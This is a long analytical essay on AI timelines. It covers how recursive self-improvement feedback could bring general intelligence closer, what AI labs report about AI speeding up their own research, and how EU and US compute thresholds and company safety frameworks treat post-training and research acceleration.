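Here *P* is the chance of general intelligence by some date, and *q* is the chance that present methods lack a necessary ingredient. *A* is the chance of arrival by that date if present methods are enough, and *B* is the chance if they are not. If the date is the end of 2030, *q* is 40%, *A* is 80% and *B* is 34%, then *P* is about 62%. A technique that speeds up the existing trend and raises *A* to 90% would raise *P* to 68%. A convincing demonstration of the missing ability that lowers *q* to 10% would instead raise *P* to 75%. Someone who shares LeCun's confidence and sets *q* near 100% should barely change their estimate of *P* in response to the faster trend.

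Such a demonstration may come gradually. In his December post, Patel compared continual learning with learning from examples in a prompt, which developers were still improving years after GPT-3 made it famous. He expected an early version of continual learning in 2026 but thought reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

### Which observations should move a forecast

An observation should move a forecast only if it was more likely under one account of the future than under another. In odds form,

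new odds = old odds × *P*(observation if early) / *P*(observation if late)

Another ECI record that fits a rise of 15 points a year was likely on both accounts, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the forecast should barely change. The same applies to a time horizon that doubles on schedule and to another high score in mathematics or programming. In December 2025 Patel already expected models to become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful more slowly. Such results confirm that models are getting stronger, but do not help decide between his view at the time and Kokotajlo's.

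*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written around the end of 2024, looked for observations that would distinguish advances that make models more powerful from those that bring general intelligence closer. Its author defined general intelligence as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. The indicators included progress on problems without clear right answers, agents that stay coherent through long and messy tasks, and at least one breakthrough a year comparable to reasoning models. The author thought the most important question was how much AI was speeding up AI research, but doubted that anyone outside the leading laboratories could tell.

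METR's assessment provides some of that information, and it should move forecasts because the AI Futures models had given so much acceleration a very low probability. The shift should be smaller than the raw figures suggest, because they cover one company over one year and surprising measurements are sometimes wrong. Similar acceleration at a second company, or in several more of Anthropic's models, would justify a larger move towards earlier dates. A return to the old pace would justify moving back towards later dates, as would reaching the end of 2027 without a Superhuman AI Researcher, provided nobody had deliberately slowed development.

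The most useful evidence for assessing Patel and Millidge's argument would be a model that learned an unfamiliar job about as quickly as a new employee, without training material made for that job. That would favour earlier dates, as would a sharp fall in the cost of adding each new skill. If developers instead have to train models separately for every occupation for years to come, the models may keep setting records while forecast dates for full automation move later.

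## How recursive self-improvement would change the sorting

The AI Futures Project brought its dates forward in November 2026 mainly because AI seemed to be speeding up AI research. If that effect keeps growing, the provisional sorting of techniques has to change. A tool that only helps engineers write and test training code could then bring general intelligence forward by more than a technique that improves a model at many other jobs.

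### What counts as recursive self-improvement

This feedback is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but people use the term for very different things. In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write that everyone agrees it refers to a feedback loop in which models' capabilities affect how models improve. Some people apply the term to any feedback of this kind. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without human help.

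Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) broadly, including for cases where people still do almost all the work or where the gains soon fade. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that this has not happened yet. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts while one says that RSI began years ago and the other says that it hasn't started.

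Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, thinks loose talk about RSI also encourages bad policy. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, he supports laws that keep people in control of how AI companies develop new systems. But he objects to treating every use of AI to improve AI, an old practice in the field, as a step towards losing that control.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" and instead model self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep getting faster even if the number of researchers, the supply of chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. Full automation of research would not guarantee this, they argue, because progress could still slow down if each discovery made the next one harder to find. They are replying to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably"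 set off an intelligence explosion. AI that only assists human researchers could also make the acceleration self-sustaining if it helped them enough.

### The loop and its threshold

The model describes the loop with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If 1% more fertiliser increases a harvest by 0.3%, the elasticity is 0.3.

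Cunningham and colleagues start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, in which researchers improve a technology and past improvements affect the pace of new ones. Here the technology is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level. Past improvements can help, by supplying better tools, or hinder, by using up the easy ideas. Call the elasticity for this direct effect *s*. AI adds a longer route:

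algorithmic efficiency → AI capability → faster research → algorithmic efficiency

Let *q* be the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency, and *p* the elasticity of the pace of research with respect to capability. The strength of the loop is the product of the two, and the total feedback is

*E* = *s* + *p* × *q*

If *E* is above 1, a 1% gain in efficiency raises the pace of improvement by more than 1%, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising. If *E* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *E* is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls unless outside inputs keep increasing.

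For example, if *s* is 0.3, *q* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.8, the loop contributes 0.4 and *E* is 0.7. If AI becomes twice as useful in research, *p* rises to 1.6 and *E* to 1.1, which is past the threshold. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below 1, and steady progress has needed ever more research effort. The studies of software and AI algorithms that Cunningham and colleagues cite found the same, so any self-sustaining acceleration would have to come from the loop through AI capability.

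Shortages can weaken each link. If agents write code well but choose experiments badly, human judgement limits the pace and more agents add little. Experiments need chips, and stronger models may need data that nobody has collected. A shortage of training compute could also leave good algorithms unused. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case,

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *C* is capability, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*. After that, capability stays at *T*² until the company gets more chips, however many discoveries its AI makes.

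Some version of this is plausible, because the transformer's advantage was small at small scale. But researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their budgets were growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI working with a fixed supply of chips might look for methods that suit small runs instead. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that past improvements in algorithms reduced the compute needed for experiments as well as for training. The paper says software progress could plausibly keep accelerating without new hardware.

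Revenue creates further loops, because a better model earns more and the company spends the money on chips and data. These loops add to the total feedback and could push it past 1 even if the research loop alone fell short. Cunningham and colleagues leave them out of their numerical estimate because they expect them to be slower and because including them would mean estimating five more elasticities.

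### Narrow capabilities and growth spurts

The research loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, and use broad capabilities for those that determine how much AI adds to the rest of the economy. The condition for accelerating algorithmic progress does not include broad capabilities. A company's algorithms could therefore improve faster every month while its models get better at nursing or management at the same pace as before.

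Whether broad capabilities also speed up depends on how much of each efficiency gain carries over to them. If a 1% gain raises broad capability by 0.5% at first but by only 0.1% later, the faster discoveries may make little difference outside AI research. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains why this could happen. An AI system can write many mathematics problems, keep those whose answers pass a check, and train on them, but it cannot so easily produce reliable data for work that no program can check. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* gives the example of robots for physical labour, which might need recordings of human perception that automated researchers cannot collect.

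Cunningham and colleagues admit that real abilities don't divide so neatly. Software and mathematics are valuable outside AI research, and progress in narrow tasks can spread to other tasks. A system aimed only at raising benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples, or how to keep learning after release, and narrow progress would then quickly become broad.

Even narrow acceleration may be brief if AI helps with only some parts of training. Suppose that training has two necessary steps whose compute costs add up, so that

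1/*A* = 1/*A₁* + 1/*A₂*

where *A₁* and *A₂* are the efficiencies of the two steps. If each step uses half the compute and AI makes the second one ten times more efficient, the whole process becomes 1.8 times more efficient. A hundredfold improvement in the second step gives 1.98, and no improvement in it can ever give more than 2. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a growth spurt. It ends unless AI also begins to improve the other step.

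A natural ceiling has the same effect. If a program runs at 50% of a chip's theoretical speed, better engineering can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, such as making a finished model run faster. They expect it to help less with new network designs, which can take large training runs to test.

An experiment at METR, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, shows how quickly returns can fall. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Each 1% speed-up from human contributors cost roughly $2,500. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress had nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only an early indication.

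### Whether the feedback is strong enough

To compare the loop with its threshold, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

*r* × *u* × 6.5 > 1

Here *r* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort combines people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have been tripling every year, which makes *r* equal to 1. The 6.5 is the number of ECI points a model gains when its training compute grows by a factor of about 2.7, which matches the 15 points per tenfold increase mentioned earlier. The proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point is *u*, which has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

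Adding one ECI point through better algorithms takes a roughly 15% gain in efficiency. In the past, research effort has had to grow about as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady. With no extra people or chips, the new model has to make up for that growth by making research roughly 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

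Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. A 9% gain compounded over 16 points is about a fourfold increase, which matches the increase in output that Anthropic's staff later reported. However, the staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the comparison mixes two models.

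Modest changes to the assumptions can widen or reverse the gap between 9% and 15%. In the table below, the top row is the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, and each row below it changes one assumption.

| Changed assumption | Needed per ECI point | Estimated per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| AI doubled staff output instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% |
| The fourfold gain applies only to staff, who account for a third of research costs | 15% | 3% |
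| The whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 19% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |

The rows with smaller gains are at least as plausible as the fourfold one. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and point out that making people faster doesn't speed up the experiments they wait for. The estimate of a third comes from a 2024 study of training costs and may be out of date.

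But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think *u* has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If early coding agents added almost nothing and later ones accounted for the whole gain, the feedback may already have passed the threshold. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration a first draft and "very loose", and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

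More data could narrow this down. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The most useful evidence would come from a randomised trial inside a company, with some teams using a stronger model and others the previous one.

### What the laboratories report about their own research

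Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase. In the second quarter of that year, a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code measure quantity and almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. The fourfold figure comes from a March poll of 130 research staff, and the company thinks the true effect was somewhat smaller.

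AI models have made large gains on tests with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. These results are strong evidence of narrow capability, but the task is easy to check, and Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts on tasks of that kind.

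Anthropic has tried to measure judgement as well. It collected 129 moments in which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, and had various models suggest the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5's suggestion was rated better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%. The figures suggest that newer Claude models choose better than older ones, but they don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen poorly.

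In another experiment, agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

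Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so the company evidently finds them useful. But according to the futurist Ramez Naam's essay *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, from September 2026, OpenAI's models work much less independently on its own research tasks than public benchmarks suggest. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, they succeeded without human help 86% of the time. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was also about 15 minutes, and the July figure was no higher than the figure for the year so far. On METR's benchmark, the corresponding task length for Mythos Preview was three hours.

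Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder for models than the benchmarks imply, though he accepts that the ratio isn't reliable because the tasks differ. He also describes an Anthropic graph in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none of them fully autonomously. Both findings are compatible with a strong loop as Cunningham and colleagues define it, because their definition includes AI assistance. But the findings make AI that improves itself without people look much further away.

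Reports by staff are the weakest evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The problems included a small sample and coarse, poorly framed questions, and METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to estimate such effects accurately. The Indian Express reports that by October, Anthropic's staff were saying its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR's assessment in November found that the company as a whole was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. Staff who finish their own tasks faster may still have to wait for experiments, colleagues or chips.

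Anthropic's own published estimates had not established even a sustained doubling. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz, and the later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's confidence interval includes values well below 2, and its wider estimate, which allows for more sources of error, runs from 1.3 to 3.

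METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but said that this figure too was very uncertain. According to Infobae, the acceleration could be smaller than it looks because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

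Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

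### Fast progress is not proof of self-sustaining progress

Naam expects AI to improve very quickly compared with almost any other technology, but he estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' main calculation implies a much smaller shortfall. Their estimate is 9% and the threshold is 15%, so the feedback would have to be only 1.7 times stronger. When the fourfold gain applies only to staff, the estimate falls to 3%, and the feedback would have to be five times stronger, which is the low end of Naam's range. Most of the apparent disagreement could therefore be about how much research as a whole speeds up when staff work faster.

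A second part of Naam's argument is now out of date. According to Noahpinion's summary of the debate, *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Naam said in September that there was no sign yet of faster AI progress. METR's assessment is such a sign, though it covers only one company. Naam's argument about diminishing returns still stands. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion also describes, found that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, and concluded that new ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find.

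Running many AI researchers at once may not overcome this. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviews experiments in which many agents work in parallel. Extra agents help solve many problems sooner, but the gains in solving harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. He admits the data are limited. If the pattern holds for AI research, a company with a million agents would quickly test the ideas it already had but might still wait a long time for a new one.

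METR's finding that AI caused most of the acceleration doesn't settle the matter either. A company can get more AI research by using a better model or by running more copies of the same one, and the extra copies need chips. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, growth in that compute is set outside the model. Progress that speeds up because a company uses 100 times as much compute for coding agents may slow down again when the supply of chips stops growing. METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute as the cause, so the sceptics mentioned in *Iron Makes Iron* could still be right to attribute Anthropic's progress to rapidly growing spending on compute.

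Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold with a different model and makes this distinction explicit. His condition resembles the one for an epidemic, which spreads if each case leads to more than one new case:

*R* = *χa* / *σ* > 1

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, *χ* is the fraction of that benefit that remains after review, testing and integration, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. More researchers or chips speed up the whole process without changing *R*. So progress can be rapid while *R* is below 1, and *R* can rise above 1 well before anyone notices that progress is accelerating.

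The fraction *χ* matters for the sorting because raising it increases *R* without making any model more capable. If *a* is 2, *σ* is 1 and 40% of the benefit survives, *R* is 0.8. If better testing and review raise the fraction to 60%, *R* becomes 1.2. Anthropic expects review to be a constraint, because people may be unable to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

The time between generations of models limits how fast the effect of a small improvement can grow. Burtsev shows that with a delay of *τ* years, the growth rate cannot exceed ln *R* / *τ*. If *R* is 1.5 and each new model takes six months to come into use, the resulting gap in capability takes at least ten months to double, however many researchers the company has. *R* can also fall below 1 again as a line of research runs out.

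Labs also learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have a feedback strength of 0.7 from their own improvements and another 0.4 from the other's. The combined value is 1.1, so together they pass the threshold, though neither would alone. A published technique can strengthen feedback across the whole field in this way, so a calculation for Anthropic alone is incomplete.

### How much of a head start is left at arrival

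Feedback also affects how much of a head start survives until general intelligence arrives. The calculation that follows is an original illustration. It borrows the total feedback *E* from Cunningham and colleagues but does not appear in their paper. Let algorithmic efficiency *A* improve at the rate

*dA/dt* = *h*(*t*) *A*ᴱ

where *h*(*t*) stands for outside research inputs, such as people and chips. General intelligence arrives when *A* reaches a fixed level.

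Dividing by *A*ᴱ and adding up over time shows that getting from one level of *A* to another always takes the same total amount of *h*. Suppose that a discovery puts the field *d* years ahead. A world without it falls behind by the research inputs of those *d* years, or about *d* × *h*(discovery). Near the arrival date *h* is larger, so supplying the missing amount takes less time:

lead at arrival ≈ *d* × *h*(discovery) / *h*(arrival)

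If outside inputs double every year and general intelligence is three years away, those inputs will be eight times larger when it arrives, and a 60-day lead will shrink to about 8 days. If stronger feedback shortens the wait to one year, the inputs will only double, and the lead will shrink to 30 days.

In the table's example, all three cases start with efficiency growing at a rate that would triple it in a year, and general intelligence requires a 23-fold increase in efficiency.

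| Total feedback *E* | Time until arrival | What remains of a 60-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 3.0 years | 8 days |
| 1 | 1.6 years | 20 days |
| 1.5 | 1.0 year | 30 days |

A 1.2-fold gain in efficiency gives a 60-day lead at the start, and Amodei describes gains of that size as routine. The illustration leaves out physical compute, so its results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones for effective compute.

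*E* does not appear in the formula for the lead. Stronger feedback preserves more of the lead only because outside inputs have less time to grow. If *h* stayed constant, the full 60 days would remain at any value of *E*. This agrees with the displacement formula, in which the shift does not depend on the arrival date. It is also consistent with the earlier result for hyperbolic growth, where a 10% gain in capability matters more if it comes early, because the same gain starts as a longer lead when progress is slow.

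The growth of *h* is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If the supply of chips and power grows more slowly, general intelligence arrives later, but more of each head start remains by then.

A technique that strengthens the feedback itself can do much more than provide a lead. In this example, raising *E* from 0.32 to 0.5 at the start brings arrival forward by more than five months, while the 1.2-fold gain in efficiency brings it forward by about eight days. Nobody has measured how much any technique changes *E*, so the comparison only shows why measuring this would be valuable.

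A rival's later discovery of the same technique also matters less when the technique speeds up research. Suppose that a new tool makes research 10% faster and that others would have built it six months later. By then, the field has completed about 18 extra days' worth of research, and it keeps those results even after everyone has the tool. A technique that improved only customer service would leave the field no such lasting gain, apart from any revenue it had earned.

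### Which techniques would move

As the feedback gets stronger, a technique's effect on AI research matters more relative to its average effect across all tasks. The table gives a revised sorting, assuming models continue to improve at research.

| Advance | Effect if feedback is weak | Effect if feedback is strong |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR on code and machine-learning experiments | Stronger models, probably a somewhat earlier date | Stronger models and a much earlier date |
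| Cheaper or better-run experiments | A somewhat earlier date | A much earlier date |
| Better testing and review of AI-written code | More reliable software | An earlier date, if review is the bottleneck |
| Expert-written data for accountancy | A stronger model for one job | About the same, apart from extra revenue |
| Expert-written data for AI research | A stronger model for one job | An earlier date |
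| A watermark for AI-generated text | Neither | Neither |

RLVR is unusually well suited to recursive self-improvement because it can train models to write code that runs correctly, make it faster and lower a measured loss, which together make up a large part of AI research. Even if RLVR did not improve essays or legal judgement, it could raise *p*, the effect of capability on the pace of research. The NanoGPT experiment suggests that the improvement could be short-lived. RLVR has the larger effect only if models also get better at the parts of research that take longer to check.

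Whether expert-written data counts as making models more powerful or as bringing general intelligence closer depends on the experts' occupation. A company that pays specialists to record how they tend failing plants gets a better gardening assistant. If it instead pays machine-learning researchers to record how they diagnose a failed training run, it may get a model that helps build its successor, though the method and cost could be identical.

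Further instruction tuning for style or politeness would do little to speed up AI research, but tuning that helps models follow vague requests correctly would speed it up, even if most users never noticed the difference. Anthropic describes an engineer who gave Claude little more than some text about a failure that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally take two or three days.

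The software loop can also include techniques that leave the model's weights unchanged. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) counts new training algorithms, improvements made after training, and ways of using more compute while a model runs. A better agent program could therefore bring general intelligence closer by organising AI researchers more effectively. Running models with less compute would have a similar effect by allowing more agents on the same chips, but the falling returns that METR and Naam describe suggest that adding agents helps less than making each one a better researcher.

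The hardest part to judge is how much AI can speed up work on entirely new methods. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* imagines a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for gains within the present approach and 200 explore new ones. Automated researchers might double the yearly improvement that the 800 achieve, or raise it by only 20% if people were already finding most of the useful gains. For the other 200, the benefit depends on how good their ideas are and whether testing them needs new data from the physical world. Hyperdimensional notes that models did not yet tend to come up with great research ideas, though a person who had one could use many agents to test it.

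If general intelligence requires a new way of learning, techniques that help those 200 people will most affect when it arrives. Techniques that help the other 800 might quickly make models much more powerful without giving them the missing ability, unless one of the many small improvements happened to supply it.

With recursive self-improvement, the sorting would depend more on which milestone is chosen. Strong narrow feedback could bring Recursive AI, which does all of AI research and development without people, very close. Replacement AI could remain distant even then, because robots still lacked data about physical work. In that case, better training for warehouse robots would hardly affect when Recursive AI arrives but could determine when Replacement AI does.

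## How laws and company policies treat the two effects

Most AI rules apply to a model once it is judged powerful enough, based on its training compute or test results. Few cover advances that speed up the development of future models without improving current ones. The European Union's AI Act illustrates this difference, because the European Commission has published a list of which computation counts towards the Act's thresholds.

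### What the compute thresholds count

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, but The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission can also evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

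The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to add up the compute. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a general rule, developers should count everything that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data, even data they later discard. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so the compute for those changes counts. The compute for generating a model's practice attempts during RLVR probably counts too, since the attempts serve much the same purpose as synthetic data. Developers can leave out safety evaluations, training a reward model, and training a larger model whose answers a smaller one imitates.

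They can also leave out exploratory research that improves a model only through lessons people learn from it. A laboratory could spend 10²⁶ operations discovering a method that halves the computation needed to train every later model, and none of those operations would count towards any model's total. This exemption covers much of the research that could bring general intelligence closer. It refers specifically to lessons learnt by humans, so it is unclear whether it covers experiments that AI agents design, run and learn from themselves.

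California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and sets its threshold ten times higher. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Threshold | Treatment of post-training |
|---|---|---|
| EU: sign that a model is general-purpose | 10²³ operations, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | Only computation that directly updates the weights counts |
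| EU: presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations | Fine-tuning and private synthetic data count |
| EU: another company's modification makes it responsible for the model | One-third of the original training compute | The test applies to the modification itself |
| California: frontier model | 10²⁶ operations | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications count |
| New York: frontier model | 10²⁶ operations | Closely modelled on California's law |

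### A technique that costs 0.31%

Counting post-training compute makes little difference when post-training uses little of it. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and then applies training like InstructGPT's, which Davidson and colleagues estimate at 0.31% of pre-training compute. The total rises to 9.03 × 10²⁴, so the model stays below the threshold whether the technique improves it as much as a 1.2-fold increase in compute would or a thousandfold one. Only a model already within about 0.3% of the threshold would cross it. The Commission allows estimates of training compute to be wrong by 30%, almost 100 times the share that the technique adds.

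If the original model is already above the threshold, its developer can't avoid the law this way. The Commission treats everything the developer does after the start of the main pre-training run as work on the same model, and the duty to assess risks continues for as long as the model is in use.

A different company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional circumstances. A company could apply 107 such techniques, at 0.31% each, and stay below that threshold. The Commission chose the threshold because it expects a modification of that size to change a model's capabilities or risks significantly. However, raters strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, though its additional training used only about a hundredth of the compute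 used to train GPT-3.

The Commission accepts that few modifications currently exceed the limit, and says the rule is meant for a time when companies use more compute on them. Reinforcement learning could bring that about, because a company that used as much compute on it as the original developer used on pre-training would reach three times the limit. The rule therefore covers post-training that uses a lot of compute much better than post-training that uses little, and it never covers a new prompt or agent program that requires no training.

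Compute thresholds can also miss models trained to imitate larger ones. Davidson and colleagues estimate that Orca, one such model, used 8.2 × 10²² operations in total. That is below the EU's 10²³ threshold for a general-purpose model, yet Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests. The Commission can still classify such a model as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks competently.

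The legal test behind the 10²⁵ threshold is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission can similarly designate a model that used less compute. But it first has to find out that a technique that takes little compute has made the model more capable. The standard also rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model whose abilities stay the same may eventually stop meeting it.

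The compute figure, by contrast, stays fixed until the Commission changes it. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a result that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 takes about 4 × 10²³ in 2026, well below the threshold. Meanwhile, growing budgets push more models above it. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

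LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and ranked work on the criteria for systemic risk lower. Those criteria matter more for techniques that use little compute. A higher threshold would exempt ordinary models from regulation, but it would also exempt more models that owe their abilities to post-training that needs little compute.

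### Safety buffers

To allow for later improvements, Davidson and colleagues propose that developers test a model for dangerous abilities using the best prompts, tools and agent programs available, and treat the result as a lower bound. Protective measures, such as restricting who can use the model, would begin before it reached the level considered dangerous. The gap between the level at which these measures begin and the dangerous level is a safety buffer.

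Anthropic's 2023 safety policy had a buffer of this kind. A model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and passed the whole test if it passed half the tasks. Davidson and colleagues think a smaller buffer might be enough if developers watch how customers use a model and can block a risky enhancement. That is difficult once people can download the weights.

The displacement formula gives a rough estimate of how much earlier a buffer would trigger protective measures. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a buffer for one technique with a gain of 5 would trigger them about seven months earlier. A buffer for two such techniques would trigger them about fourteen months earlier if the gains multiplied fully, which Davidson and colleagues doubt. They know of no ceiling on the total gain from enhancements, so nobody can say how large a buffer would be sufficient, and a very large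 one would restrict many harmless models.

A buffer affects when a company protects a model, but it doesn't restrict research on the next model unless the company also limits its own researchers' use of the protected one.

### Would limits on compute slow research?

Davidson and colleagues also note that a system for monitoring large training runs would miss cheap enhancements, which many more groups can afford. If GPT-4's training compute cost $50 million, as they estimate, an enhancement costing 0.31% of that would cost about $155,000. They conclude that regulators also need ways to oversee post-training and deployment.

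Barnett examined whether much stricter limits would slow the discovery of better algorithms. He counted how many of the 36 pre-training innovations in his catalogue came from experiments that would have fit under various compute caps. About half of the innovations would still have been possible if regulators had limited each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, or each group to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

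One cap he describes is a budget of 10²¹ operations a month. The transformer's experiments would have used only 4% of one month's budget. ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory needs over many chips, would have stayed well within a limit on operations but needed about six times the hardware of an eight-chip group, so the two kinds of cap stop different discoveries.

Barnett says his method probably overstates the effect of caps, because researchers with less compute would use it more carefully or run their chips for longer. He also concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states that already have enough chips for such experiments.

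Half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress, though, and the count leaves out most of the later tests that show whether a method still works at large scale. Stricter limits may also have a greater effect in future, as experiments need more computing power. If his trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100 chips. A cap at that level might slow discovery, and it would still be 10 to 100 times below what companies used to train leading models in 2025.

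Caps would also slow AI more directly, by stopping the growth of physical compute. Suppose general intelligence needs 100 times today's effective compute. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, reaching that level takes 1.7 years. If a cap froze physical compute but didn't slow algorithmic progress, it would take 4.2 years. So although Barnett's result is a reason to doubt that caps would stop research, a cap could still delay general intelligence considerably.

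### Company thresholds for automated AI research

The rules that come closest to addressing the pace of AI progress are in AI companies' own safety frameworks. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025), which followed a two-day workshop with 20 experts, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose policies cover AI that improves AI. Google DeepMind, for example, warned in its policy that people might misuse models able to speed up AI progress, and so obtain or spread other powerful models unsafely.

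Three companies' frameworks from 2025 set these thresholds:

| Company | Lower or separate threshold | Threshold for much faster or automated research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | AI fully automates AI research, or a new generation of models takes one-fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic | AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | AI causes a dramatic acceleration, such as two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one |
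| Google DeepMind | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

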